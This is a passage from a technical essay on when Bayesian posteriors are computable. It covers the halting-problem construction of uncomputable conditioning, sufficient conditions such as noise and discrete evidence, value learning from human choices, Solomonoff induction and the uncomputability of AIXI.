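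$$p(x\mid n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if machine } n \text{ never halts}\\ 4/3 & \text{if it halts and digit } t_n \text{ of } x \text{ is } 0\\ 2/3 & \text{if it halts and digit } t_n \text{ of } x \text{ is } 1\end{cases}$$

Bayes' rule now applies with densities in place of probabilities:

$$P(N=k\mid X=x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)\,P(N=k)}{\phi(x)},\qquad \phi(x)=\sum_n p(x\mid n)\,\tfrac45\,5^{-n}$$

This posterior is continuous except at fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and the signal lands on one of those with probability zero.

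Ackerman and colleagues print a picture of a closely related distribution in which the type is also a real number. Regions that look evenly grey at one resolution can show stripes at a higher one. Telling whether a region is truly even or has stripes too fine to print would require solving the halting problem.

### Reading the answers off the denominator

If we multiply the denominator by 15/4, it becomes

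$$\tfrac{15}{4}\,\phi(x)=\sum_n a_n(x)\,5^{-n},\qquad a_n(x)=3\,p(x\mid n)$$

Each $a_n(x)$ is 2, 3 or 4, so these values are the sum's digits in base 5. The digit for machine $n$ is 3 if the machine never halts and 2 or 4 if it does. If the sum begins 3.43, for example, machines 0 and 2 never halt, and machine 1 halts at a step where the signal has the digit 0.

Anyone who could compute $\phi(x)$ to any accuracy could read off these digits in order. $\phi(x)$ lies between 2.5 and 3 if its first digit is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if it is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if it is 4, so an estimate with an error below 0.25 determines the digit for machine 0. Subtracting that digit and multiplying by five makes the next digit the first, so an estimate of $\phi(x)$ five times as accurate determines the digit for machine 1.

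The posterior for a single type would be enough to compute $\phi(x)$. For type 0, the numerator is $0.8\,p(x\mid 0)$, which depends on whether and when machine 0 halts. These are fixed facts that someone could write into the program by hand, even if no general method finds them. Dividing the numerator by the posterior for type 0 then gives the denominator, $\phi(x)$, which encodes whether each of the other machines halts.

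The proof covers programs that work for only some signals, and signals whose random digits happen to contain information about halting. It shows that if a program gave correct posteriors on any set $R$ of signals with probability above 5/6, someone could use it to solve the halting problem, whatever it did outside $R$.

The figure of 5/6 comes from the densities. At worst a type has density 4/3 on half of the unit interval and 2/3 on the other half, so a set of length 3/4 has probability at most $\frac12\cdot\frac43+\frac14\cdot\frac23=\frac56$. The set $R$ must therefore be longer than 3/4. To decide whether machine 0 halts, we use the program to collect intervals of signals on which it confirms that the base-5 number exceeds 3. If the machine never halts, the number exceeds 3 for every signal, so the intervals eventually cover $R$ and their total length passes 3/4. If the machine halts,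 the number exceeds 3 only for signals with a 0 in the relevant place, which make up half of the unit interval. Mistakes outside $R$ can add less than a quarter, so the total never reaches 3/4. We can run machine 0 and collect intervals at the same time. Eventually either the machine halts or the length passes 3/4, and the two cannot both happen. The same procedure settles machine 1, machine 2 and so on.

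This argument uses only lower bounds on the denominator, and a symmetric argument uses only upper bounds. The posterior is therefore not even lower semicomputable, so a learner may not be able to compute increasing lower bounds that converge to it.

This time, the posterior is not even $L^1$-computable. If it were, then for every $r$ a program could compute it on a set of signals with probability at least $1-2^{-r}$. For $r=3$, that probability is at least 7/8, which is more than 5/6, and no program can compute the posterior on a set that large.

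### Smoother and simpler examples

The densities in the main construction still jump where the biased digit changes. Ackerman and colleagues remove the jumps by replacing the biased digit and what follows it with a random number whose density is infinitely differentiable. The new density equals 4/3 on three eighths of the interval and 2/3 on another three eighths, with smooth ramps in between. Three quarters of the signals therefore have the same densities as before. The posterior now has a version that is continuous everywhere, which leaves no ambiguity about its value at any point, but the posterior is still uncomputable on any set of signals with probability above 11/12.

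*On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) gives a simpler smooth example in which the posterior at a single signal encodes the halting problem. Each machine $m$ has two types, $2m$ and $2m+1$, each with prior probability $2^{-m-2}$. If machine $m$ never halts, both types send uniform signals. If it halts at step $k$, type $2m$ has signal density $1+\cos(2^{k+1}\pi x)$ and type $2m+1$ has signal density $1-\cos(2^{k+1}\pi x)$. When $k$ is large, the waves in these densities are very narrow and average out over any wider interval, so a program can find the probability of an interval by running the machine for a limited number of steps. The two densities in each pair average to 1, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is exactly 1 for every signal.

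Now suppose the signal is 0, where every wave peaks. If machine $m$ never halts, types $2m$ and $2m+1$ keep their prior probabilities. If $m$ halts, the probability of type $2m$ doubles and that of type $2m+1$ falls to zero. Each of these posteriors is a simple fraction, but no program can compute the right fraction for every $m$, or even decide in every case whether the signal rules a type out.

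Another construction uses the number $h$ from the discussion of the halting problem, or any other uncomputable number that a program can approach from below. Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi (2016), in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited*, start with a uniform distribution over a square, with the signal on the horizontal axis and the hypothesis on the vertical one. They slide all the mass below height $h$ sideways onto vertical lines at the binary fractions. They do this in stages, as the computable lower bounds on $h$ rise, and spread each new slice over more closely spaced lines. For a strip of a given width, all but finitely many stages leave its total mass unchanged, so the joint distribution is computable. But if the signal is any number other than a binary fraction, the hypothesis must lie above $h$, and its posterior is uniform between $h$ and 1, with density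 $1/(1-h)$, which no program can compute. This example is easier to follow than the main construction, but its posterior does not vary continuously with the signal.

### How much remains computable

An uncomputable posterior may still be known roughly. In the main construction, the denominator $\phi(x)$ is a weighted average of densities that all lie between 2/3 and 4/3, so it lies in that range too. The posterior for type $k$ is its prior multiplied by $p(x\mid k)/\phi(x)$, which is between 1/2 and 2, so a signal can at most double or halve the probability of any type.

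The posterior probability of type 0 has tighter bounds, 2/3 and 8/9, because that type has most of the prior probability and dominates the average. Suppose type 0 prefers tea and every other type prefers coffee, with the same stakes as in the earlier example. Asking is worth 0.9 and serving tea is worth at most 0.889, so the learner can conclude that it should ask without determining whether any of the machines halts.

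If the penalty for asking is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the best action again depends on which machines halt. Suppose machine 0 never halts. If machine 1 halts, the learner should serve tea if the signal's digit at that step is 1 and ask if it is 0. If machine 1 never halts, the choice depends on machine 2 in the same way, and so on down the list. No program can always choose the better action, but the largest possible difference in value between the two actions shrinks with each machine ruled out. Once the learner knows that machines 0 and 1 never halt, that difference is at most about 0.011.

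Each machine whose behaviour is known, including the halting step if there is one, reduces the uncertainty by a factor of five. Once we know how the first five machines behave, we know the posteriors for those five types to within about 0.03%. So for any fixed accuracy, there is a program that achieves it using a short built-in table of facts about the first few machines. But no general method can produce the table as the required accuracy increases. The list eventually reaches machines that search for counterexamples to open conjectures, and then machines whose behaviour no known method can determine.

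A learner that reads the signal one digit at a time also has a computable posterior at every stage. Given type $n$, the first $m$ digits have probability $2^{-m}$ multiplied by 1, 4/3 or 2/3, and the learner can find out which by running machine $n$ for $m$ steps. The resulting posterior is the one we would get by assuming that every machine still running will run forever. It converges to the posterior given the whole signal, but the learner can never tell how close it is. Even after a trillion digits, machine 1 may still halt and move the posterior for type 0 from 0.80 to 0.76 or 0.85. No program can work out how many digits guarantee a given average accuracy, because the posterior would then be $L^1$-computable, and it isn't.

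### A program for every model

The main construction gives one model whose posterior no program can compute. Ackerman and colleagues also asked what a single program could do for all models. Such a program would take a description of any computable joint model and an observed signal, and output true facts about the posterior, for example that a certain set of hypotheses has probability above 0.3. It wouldn't have to output every such fact or compute the posterior to any particular accuracy.

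No such program can guarantee even this. For any such program, any computable model and any computable signal, there is another description of the same model for which the program never outputs an informative fact about the posterior at that signal.

The reason is that conditioning is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose an exact signal $x$ has probability zero in a model, and we alter the model so that, one time in a million, it produces exactly $x$ together with a hypothesis of our choice. The joint distribution has hardly changed, but someone who now observes $x$ must be certain of that hypothesis. Reading more of a model's description specifies the joint distribution more closely, but after any finite amount of reading, the posterior given $x$ could still be anything.

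The proof uses this freedom to construct a new description on which the inference program fails. The new description copies an ordinary description of the model line by line, while also running the inference program on its own text. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.) If the inference program outputs a fact about the posterior, the new description switches to a nearby model that agrees with every line so far but makes that fact false. An inference program that is always correct can therefore never output anything for the new description, so the switch never happens and the new description remains a faithful copy of the original. The argument requires the inference program to handle models that put all their probability on finitely many points. Ackerman and colleagues say that similar results hold for models with continuous densities, where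 a narrow spike replaces the exact point.

A universal program can fail to output anything about the original model even when that model is trivial. Suppose the signal is independent of the type, so that the posterior equals the prior. A program written for that one model could simply print the prior and always be right. In the halting construction, by contrast, no program can compute the posterior to every accuracy, however well its author knows the model. The author can still guarantee an answer within a factor of two, because the author knows that the densities stay between 2/3 and 4/3. A sampling program alone does not provide this information.

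### How uncomputable is conditioning?

Logicians compare the difficulty of uncomputable problems by imagining an oracle, a device that answers every question of a certain kind, and asking what a program could do with its help. By this measure, computing the posterior in the main construction and solving the halting problem are equally hard. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program could check which of the first few machines halt, run those to find out when, and fill in enough of the table for any required accuracy. Conversely, any oracle that allowed a program to compute the posterior on more than 5/6 of the signals would also allow it to solve the halting problem.

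Ackerman and colleagues (2015) determined how uncomputable conditioning is in general. They studied disintegration, the task of turning a joint distribution into the complete map from signals to posteriors. When signals can fall anywhere and this map is continuous, disintegration is exactly as hard as Lim, an operation that takes a sequence converging at an unknown rate and returns its limit. The two are strongly Weihrauch equivalent, meaning that a program can convert a problem of either kind into a single problem of the other kind and convert the solution back. Lim plays a role in the Weihrauch classification similar to that of the halting problem among sets of whole numbers.

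One half of the proof uses the waves described above. The other half replaces the exact signal $x$ with a small interval around it. The interval has positive probability, so a program can compute the posterior given that the signal falls inside it. As the intervals shrink, these posteriors converge to the one at $x$. The program lacks only a way to tell when an interval is small enough, which one use of Lim provides.

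Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch (2011), in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, had already found a similar equivalence for the more general problem of computing the density of one distribution relative to another. Posteriors are densities of this kind, but as Ackerman and colleagues point out, the densities in the earlier proof do not correspond to conditional probabilities, so conditioning could still have been easier.

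Conditioning in these models thus requires one limit and no more, so the posteriors meet Leike and Hutter's minimum standard of limit computability.

### Are the examples contrived?

Nobody would choose any of these distributions as a model of human behaviour. In the MIRI interview, Roy calls the one in the main theorem "pathological" and says that the proof works by conditioning "a specially crafted distribution". The theorem gives a designer no reason to think that the posterior of a particular human model is uncomputable. The posterior is computable in many ordinary models, including those with enough smooth noise in the measurements.

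The theorem rules out a universal procedure for conditioning, which would be useful in practice. In a probabilistic programming language, the user writes a model as a program that generates samples, and the language is supposed to supply the inference. The most expressive of these languages can describe every computable distribution, so none of them can condition correctly in every model its users can write. Ackerman and colleagues offer this as the reason support for continuous evidence has remained incomplete.

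Di Gianantonio and Edalat (2025), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming*, attribute the problem to the kind of event the learner conditions on. A measurement can confirm that a signal lies in some open interval, but not that it equals $x$ to infinitely many digits. Their framework admits only events that a finite observation can confirm or rule out, which makes conditioning computable. This is a good solution for a learner with real instruments, which only ever sees finitely many digits. However, it doesn't make the posterior given the whole signal computable, and the halting construction shows that a learner may be unable to tell how far its finite-digit posterior is from that one.

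The objection also has less force if a learner writes its own models. Suppose it searches through programs for a human model that fits its data, and must reject any program whose posterior is uncomputable. No test can do this in every case. Take any machine $M$ and modify the main construction so that the signal consists of fair coin flips while $M$ runs, followed by the original digits if $M$ halts. A program can still sample from this model. If $M$ never halts, the signal is pure noise and the posterior equals the prior. If $M$ halts, the posterior is as uncomputable as before. A test that sorted such models correctly would decide whether $M$ halts, so a designer who wants computable posteriors has to restrict the learner in advance to a class of models that guarantees them.

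## When is the posterior computable?

A designer can avoid the halting construction by restricting the choice of models. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable under four conditions, which cover many of the models statisticians use. In the halting construction, a program can generate a signal for any type of person but cannot compute the density of a given signal under that type. Each condition either makes that density computable or makes it unnecessary.

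### Evidence in separate values

The simplest condition applies to evidence with discrete values, such as a count or a choice from a menu. If the model gives every value positive probability and a program can tell the values apart, the posterior is computable for each value, even if there are infinitely many.

Rejection sampling, the guess-and-check method that Roy described, proves this. Let $H$ be the hypothesis, $D$ the evidence, $d$ the value observed and $p=P(D=d)$. The program runs the model again and again with fresh coin flips, stops at the first run that produces $d$, and returns the hypothesis from that run. Run $n$ is the first match with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$. When $p$ is positive these probabilities sum to 1, so the program is certain to stop, apart from a set of coin flips with probability zero. The probability that it returns a hypothesis in a set $A$ is

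$$\sum_{n\ge1}(1-p)^{n-1}P(H\in A,\,D=d)=\frac{P(H\in A,\,D=d)}{p}=P(H\in A\mid D=d)$$

The program therefore draws exact samples from the posterior. To calculate the posterior with a guaranteed error bound, it can try every sequence of coin flips up to some length instead of flipping at random. Suppose the finished runs that match the evidence have total probability 0.30 for "prefers tea" and 0.10 for "prefers coffee", and unfinished runs have total probability 0.02. The posterior for tea is lowest if every unfinished run would match the evidence and favour coffee, which gives 0.30/0.42, or 0.714. It is highest if they would all match and favour tea, which gives 0.32/0.42, or 0.762. Longer sequences leave less probability in unfinished runs, so the two bounds converge on the true posterior.

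This argument fails for the halting construction because the signal there never ends, so no run produces all of it. When the evidence is a single discrete value, each run produces it in finite time, and nothing a machine does afterwards can change the value's likelihood.

The average number of runs before a match is $1/p$. If the evidence is 25 choices, each equally likely to go either way, then $p=2^{-25}$ and the program needs about 34 million runs to draw one sample from the posterior. At a million runs per second, that takes 34 seconds. For 50 choices it takes about 36 years. A learner that can compute likelihoods directly may avoid these repeated runs. If tea and coffee are the only hypotheses, for example, it needs one multiplication per choice.

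### Evidence with a computable density

The sampler above would never match an exact continuous signal, but we can still apply Bayes' rule using densities. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the posterior is computable if the density $p(x\mid u)$ of a signal $x$ under a hypothesis $u$ is positive, bounded and computable.

A modified form of rejection sampling works here too. The program draws a hypothesis $u$ from the prior and, without generating a signal, accepts it with probability $p(x\mid u)/M$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the density. Each hypothesis is then accepted in proportion to its prior multiplied by its density, as Bayes' rule requires. The average number of draws is $M$ divided by the denominator in Bayes' rule.

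In the halting construction, the density is at most 4/3 and the denominator at least 2/3, so this sampler would need no more than two draws on average. But it cannot carry out the acceptance step. It should accept a type with probability 3/4 if the type's machine never halts, and with probability 1 or 1/2 if the machine halts. While the machine is still running, the sampler cannot always decide whether to accept, and it cannot compute how long to wait.

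The bound $M$ on the density also matters, because without it a hypothesis with a tiny prior probability could have an enormous density at the observed signal and dominate the posterior. Given the bound, hypotheses whose prior probabilities add up to $\delta$ contribute at most $M\delta$ to the denominator, so a program can leave out improbable hypotheses and still bound its error.

The density only has to be conditioned on the part of the hypothesis that directly affects the signal. Suppose a person's values affect how long they take to choose a drink only through how strongly they prefer tea. Then a computable, bounded density for the time given the strength of that preference is enough. The model of the person's other values can be arbitrarily elaborate, as long as a program can sample from it.

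A probabilistic programming language can enforce this condition. The language in *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) lets users condition on continuous data only if they supply a bounded, computable density. Users can still write the halting construction as a model, but they cannot condition on its signal because they cannot supply the required density.

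### Blurred signals

Noise can supply a computable density where the original signal has none. Suppose the learner observes $X=U+E$, where $U$ is the true signal and $E$ is noise that is independent of everything else in the model. The density of the observation is then

$$p(x\mid u)=p_E(x-u)$$

which depends only on the noise. If $p_E$ is bounded and computable, the posterior given $X$ is computable, even when the posterior given $U$ is not. A program that samples the noise may not be enough to compute its density, but Ackerman and colleagues note that sufficiently smooth computable noise always has a computable density.

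*Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) gives the example of noise distributed uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A learner who sees a noisy reading $x$ learns only that the true signal lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. This event normally has positive probability, so ordinary rejection sampling works.

In the halting construction, a machine that halts at a late step gives its type a density with very narrow stripes, which noise averages out. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01, and a machine has run for 20 steps without halting. Halting later would change the density of the noisy signal by less than 0.00001, so the learner can treat the machine as one that never halts and still bound the error. If the noise is ten thousand times smaller, 33 steps are enough for the same bound.

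A designer cannot always compute a noiseless posterior to a desired accuracy by adding a little noise to the model. In the halting construction, the posterior given the blurred signal converges to the noiseless posterior as the noise shrinks, but no program can work out how little noise gives a desired accuracy. If one could, the learner would compute the posterior at that noise level and so obtain the noiseless posterior to that accuracy, which is impossible.

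A designer who tests smaller and smaller amounts of noise may therefore be misled. The posterior might hold steady while the standard deviation falls from a hundredth to a billionth, then change once the noise is narrow enough to reveal the stripes of a machine that halts very late.

It also matters whether the noise is actually in the data. A learner could add a random number to a clean signal and condition on the sum. Its posterior would then be correct for the blurred evidence, though the learner would have lost some information. But if it conditions on the clean signal while treating it as noisy, its model is false, and its posterior may be wrong by an amount that no general method can bound.

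### Observations in any order

The fourth condition applies to exchangeable sequences of observations and does not require a density. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden distribution once and then drawn every observation independently from it. Ackerman and colleagues describe a method by Freer and Roy for computing the posterior over the hidden distribution from an algorithm that generates the sequence. The algorithm must supply a predictive rule, which gives the probabilities for the next observation given the earlier ones.

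For example, suppose that after $k$ tea choices out of $n$, the rule gives tea a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next choice. After three teas in a row, the probability of another tea is $\frac45$, and the probability of two more is $\frac45\times\frac56=\frac23$. If $\theta$ is the person's hidden long-run rate of choosing tea, then $\frac45$ and $\frac23$ are the posterior averages of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$. The probabilities of longer runs of tea give the averages of higher powers, and all these averages together determine the posterior for $\theta$.

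The halting construction provides no such rule. Its program draws a type and then generates a signal from that type. Predicting a second signal from the same person given the first would require the posterior, which no program can compute.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption about people, who learn, get bored and change their minds. Even where it holds, $\theta$ describes only how often the person picks tea. A value learner still needs a human model to infer what the person wants from that rate.

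### Conditions for a value learner

The usual models of choice from a finite menu meet the discrete condition. One is the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit model. Another is the probit model, which Benavoli and colleagues use. It adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the utility of each option, and the person picks whichever total is higher. The probability of choosing $z$ over $y$ is then

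$$P(z\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u(z)-u(y)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$. Both models give every option a positive probability, so every finite record of choices has positive probability too. If the prior is computable and a program can compute the utilities under each hypothesis, the posterior is computable. This covers infinitely many hypotheses, such as the smooth utility curves over which Benavoli and colleagues place their prior.

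Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who never errs. The likelihood of a choice is then 1 for every utility function that ranks the chosen option higher and 0 for the rest, so the learner discards the utility functions that disagree with the record of choices. They assume that no two options have equal utility, which avoids problems with zero probability. The posterior is still computable for this person as long as the prior assigns zero probability to ties and positive probability to the record.

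If a person picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, no fixed utility function without ties fits both choices. The record of choices therefore has probability zero, and rejection sampling runs forever. While the sampler runs, the learner cannot tell whether the record has probability zero or is merely very improbable. A programmer could add a check for contradictions in this simple case, but no program can detect zero probability in every computable model.

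For continuous signals, the posterior's value at a single point may be arbitrary, so we also have to choose a version of the posterior. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) uses disintegrations to make this choice. In models with a positive, bounded and continuous density, Bayes' rule gives a natural version. A learner that measures response times or eye movements therefore needs a density for them, which instrument noise can provide.

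A learner that does not know the amount of noise, $\sigma$, can put a prior on it. This is harmless for choices from a menu, because a probability never exceeds 1. For a continuous signal, a bell curve has a peak height of about $0.4/\sigma$, so a prior that allows $\sigma$ arbitrarily close to zero violates the bound on the density. A designer can restore the bound by setting a minimum for $\sigma$, if the instrument justifies one. Otherwise, the prior must make very small values of $\sigma$ rare enough that the program can bound their total contribution.

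None of these remedies helps if the prior itself is uncomputable, as in the earlier tea example with prior probability $h$.

### Is the noise in human choice real?

Noise is more than a mathematical device, because people do reverse their choices. Benavoli and colleagues list several causes, including time pressure, limited computation and difficulty telling similar options apart. They also show that the way a learner asks questions can create noise. Suppose a person cannot distinguish options whose utilities differ by less than $\sigma$. If the real difference is half of $\sigma$ and they must pick one, the probit model predicts that they will pick the worse option 36% of the time. If the learner accepts "I can't tell" as an answer, it can record the same person's answers without errors. Forced choices between incomparable options produce the same apparent errors.

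For choices from a menu, computability does not depend on the source of the noise, because discrete evidence is enough, but the learner's decisions may still depend on it. In the tea example, two tea choices gave a posterior of 0.881 under the Boltzmann rule with $\alpha=1$, so the learner asked. Under the probit model with $\sigma=1$, the same two choices give 0.910, so the learner serves tea. Both posteriors are computable, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either model.

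For continuous signals, whether the posterior is computable may depend on whether the signals are actually noisy. Every camera and clock has some error, so the learner has good reason to include noise. It is harder to justify assuming that the error is independent of what the person wants, since a person's hand may shake more when the stakes are high. If the size of the error does depend on what the person wants, the learner needs a computable density that includes this dependence. A bell curve chosen only because it is easy to work with makes the posterior computable, but the resulting model may not describe the actual person.

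### Should rational credences be computable?

Some philosophers now build computability into their account of rational belief, a programme Lopez-Wild calls computable Bayesian epistemology. Traditional Bayesian epistemology describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power, while theories of bounded rationality adjust their standards to each agent's memory and speed. Lopez-Wild proposes a position between them, in which an agent's credences (its degrees of belief) must be computable but may take any finite amount of time and memory to compute. The argument is that "ought" implies "can", so a rule that no program can follow does not bind any real agent. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild extends the requirement to utility functions and describes it as realistic and quite permissive.

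One drawback of Lopez-Wild's principle is that conditioning is no longer a universal rule. Some computable models have uncomputable posteriors, and the principle implies that an agent with such a model has no duty to condition exactly. Lopez-Wild leaves open which rule should replace conditioning and how to compare the candidates. The standard arguments for Bayesian norms also have no computable versions yet. These include the Dutch book theorems, which show that an agent with incoherent credences will accept bets that are certain to lose money. But the principle does not force anyone to give up conditioning, because an agent could instead have a duty to adopt models that meet conditions like those above. A designer can choose such models.

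Computability also rules out some credences that look reasonable. De Finetti thought that a person could regard every whole number as equally likely to win a lottery. Each finite set of numbers would then have probability 0 and the set of all numbers probability 1. Suppose a program learns, one number at a time, that a set contains 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point it must estimate the set's probability to within 1/2. If it answers 1, the set may end at the next number, and if it answers 0, the set may go on forever. Lopez-Wild proves that the same difficulty affects every probability function that obeys the addition rule for finitely many separate events but not for infinitely many, provided the events can be built up from a countable list. Lopez-Wild takes this result as a reason to require that the rule hold for infinitely many events too. According to *That Does Not Compute* (2023), computable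 agents also cannot satisfy the norm that credences should match objective chances, on several accounts of what chance is.

Computable agents can still learn a great deal. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, report that such agents are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random data streams, which are those that pass every effective test of typicality. Their 2024 paper also identifies when the convergence has a computable rate, which would tell a learner how much data it needs for a given accuracy. However, typicality is defined by the agent's own prior, so the guarantee may not cover a person who is highly atypical under that prior. The choice of prior therefore still matters, and *Testing for Priors* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) develops a method that a program could in principle use to choose one.

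Requiring an agent to be computable can also keep it from becoming confident. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers a learner that predicts the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones and knows that some program generates the sequence. Without computational limits, the learner could give every such sequence a positive prior probability and would eventually become arbitrarily confident in the right answer.

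A computable Bayesian can match the predictions of any computable learner, including one that sometimes runs forever without answering. For each prediction, the Bayesian starts by giving 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. If the other learner answers after $k$ steps, the Bayesian shifts its probability towards that answer by $10^{-(k+1)}$. A program can compute this probability to any accuracy, because a late answer hardly changes it. But the Bayesian never becomes confident, even if the digit it favours is always right.

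Belot proves that no better construction can fully remove this problem. One example is the set of sequences in which the number of zeros before the first 1 is the index of a program that generates the sequence. A computable Bayesian can learn to predict all of them, but for any margin around 1/2, there is a sequence on which its probabilities fall within that margin infinitely often. Its prior also cannot give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences, even though the true sequence is known to be computable. A value learner that predicted a person's choices with probabilities this close to 1/2 would never reach the 0.9 it needs to serve tea without asking.

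## What changes when the hypotheses are all computer programs?

A designer who uses only models with computable posteriors may exclude every correct model of the person the learner meets. The learner that ignored distance became sure of the wrong drink because none of its hypotheses described the person correctly. One response is to rule out as little as possible by taking all programs as hypotheses. If some program could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, including lapses and changes of mind, then one of those hypotheses is correct. Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner of this kind in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the proposal mathematically rigorous.

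Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive probability, so the learner has to give some programs more probability than others. Solomonoff's universal prior gives more to shorter programs.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Write a person's choices as a string of digits, 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. Take a universal machine $U$, which can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The mixture $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$:

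$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

$|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits, counting only what the machine has to read before it prints $x$. The learner predicts that the next choice after $x$ will be tea with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$. Leike and Hutter note that one can equally define $M$ as a weighted sum over hypotheses, $M(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to $x$ and every weight $w_\nu$ is positive.

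It follows that $M(x)\ge w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every hypothesis, a property called dominance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the mixture's success to this inequality. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the whole sequence of a person's choices. Then $M$ never gives the record a probability below $2^{-20}$, however long it grows. Each time the learner gives the actual choice a probability of one half or less, the record's probability at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times. If the choices are partly random but follow computable probabilities, the learner's predictions converge to those probabilities with probability one. Program length thus limits the learner's total error, and guarantees for agents that imitate people can use a similar bound.

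The size of the budget depends on the machine. The same pattern might take 20 bits in one programming language and 1,000 in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other if a fixed number of bits is added to each program, but that number can be arbitrarily large if the second machine is odd enough. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity matters here. Dominance only requires a positive weight for every hypothesis, and the guarantee of eventual success follows from dominance alone.

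Predicting a person's choices is only part of value learning, since Armstrong and Mindermann's learner could predict every choice without identifying what the person wanted. A value learner would therefore apply the universal prior to programs that specify both a utility function and a world model, and would still need a model of the human to link them to behaviour.

### A ratio of two rising numbers

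No program can list exactly the programs that always produce proper probabilities, although a mixture of only those would be tidier. The same problem arises in the simpler case of programs that turn whole numbers into whole numbers and always stop. If a program could list exactly these programs, we could write a new one that, given $n$, runs the $n$th program on $n$ and adds 1. The new program would always stop but differ from every program on the list. Listing all programs is easy if we also accept those that sometimes run forever.

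Levin's version accepts them. Some programs then print the first ten choices and never print an eleventh. They contribute to $M(x)$ but to neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$, so that

$$M(x)\ge M(x0)+M(x1)$$

and the inequality can be strict. A function of this kind is a semimeasure, a probability distribution that may lose some of its probability as the string grows.

$M$ is lower semicomputable because a program can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever one of them finishes printing $x$, just as we approached $h$ earlier. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall before it settles, as we saw with Bayes' rule. For example, if a slow program finally prints ten teas followed by a coffee, the estimate for another tea after ten teas falls. Because the estimates do eventually settle, the predictions are limit computable.

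Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can even produce lower bounds that rise towards $M$'s prediction. Suppose a program produced such bounds on the probability of tea, and a person drank tea until the bound for another tea passed one half, then drank one coffee, and repeated this forever. The bound must pass one half each time, because "nothing but tea from now on" is a computable pattern that $M$ would eventually learn. The person's actual sequence is also computable, yet $M$ assigns tea a probability above one half just before every coffee. This contradicts the guarantee that $M$ learns every computable sequence.

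Leike and Hutter worked out how far each variant of the prior lies beyond ordinary computation, measured by the oracle a program would need to compute it. A function is limit computable, or $\Delta_2$, exactly when a program with an oracle for the halting problem could compute it. At $\Delta_3$ the program needs a stronger oracle that decides halting for programs that use a halting oracle. Each further level adds another such step.

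| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Probability of the next digit |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| $M$, rescaled at each step so that nothing is lost | limit computable | limit computable |
| Only programs that print forever | not limit computable | $\Delta_3$ |
| Only programs that print forever, rescaled | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_3$ |

Discarding the programs that stop printing therefore makes the problem harder, because the learner must first determine which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter prove that the last two versions are not limit computable for particular universal machines, whereas the results for $M$ hold for every universal machine.

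### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this learner to an agent that acts. In each round the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that generate observations and rewards in response to actions. If $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, with later rewards discounted, AIXI follows the policy

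$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. No other agent gets more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though others may do better in a particular environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no version of AIXI is computable. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could simulate it, give a reward of 0 as long as AIXI did what the simulation predicted, and give a reward of 1 in every round after its first departure. AIXI would learn to predict its rewards while following its policy, so its estimate of the future reward from that policy would fall towards zero. This environment is also one of AIXI's hypotheses and starts with some positive weight $w$. Everything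 AIXI sees agrees with that hypothesis, so its weight never falls, and departing from the policy would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, infinite future, original definition | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI, infinite future, revised definition | $\Delta_3$ | limit computable |
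| AIXI, fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | limit computable |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | limit computable | computable |

These are upper bounds. Exact optimality adds a level because ties are hard to confirm, as when the posterior for tea was exactly 0.9. A near-optimal agent, whose expected reward is always within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, can ignore ties, and $\varepsilon$ may shrink over time at any computable rate.

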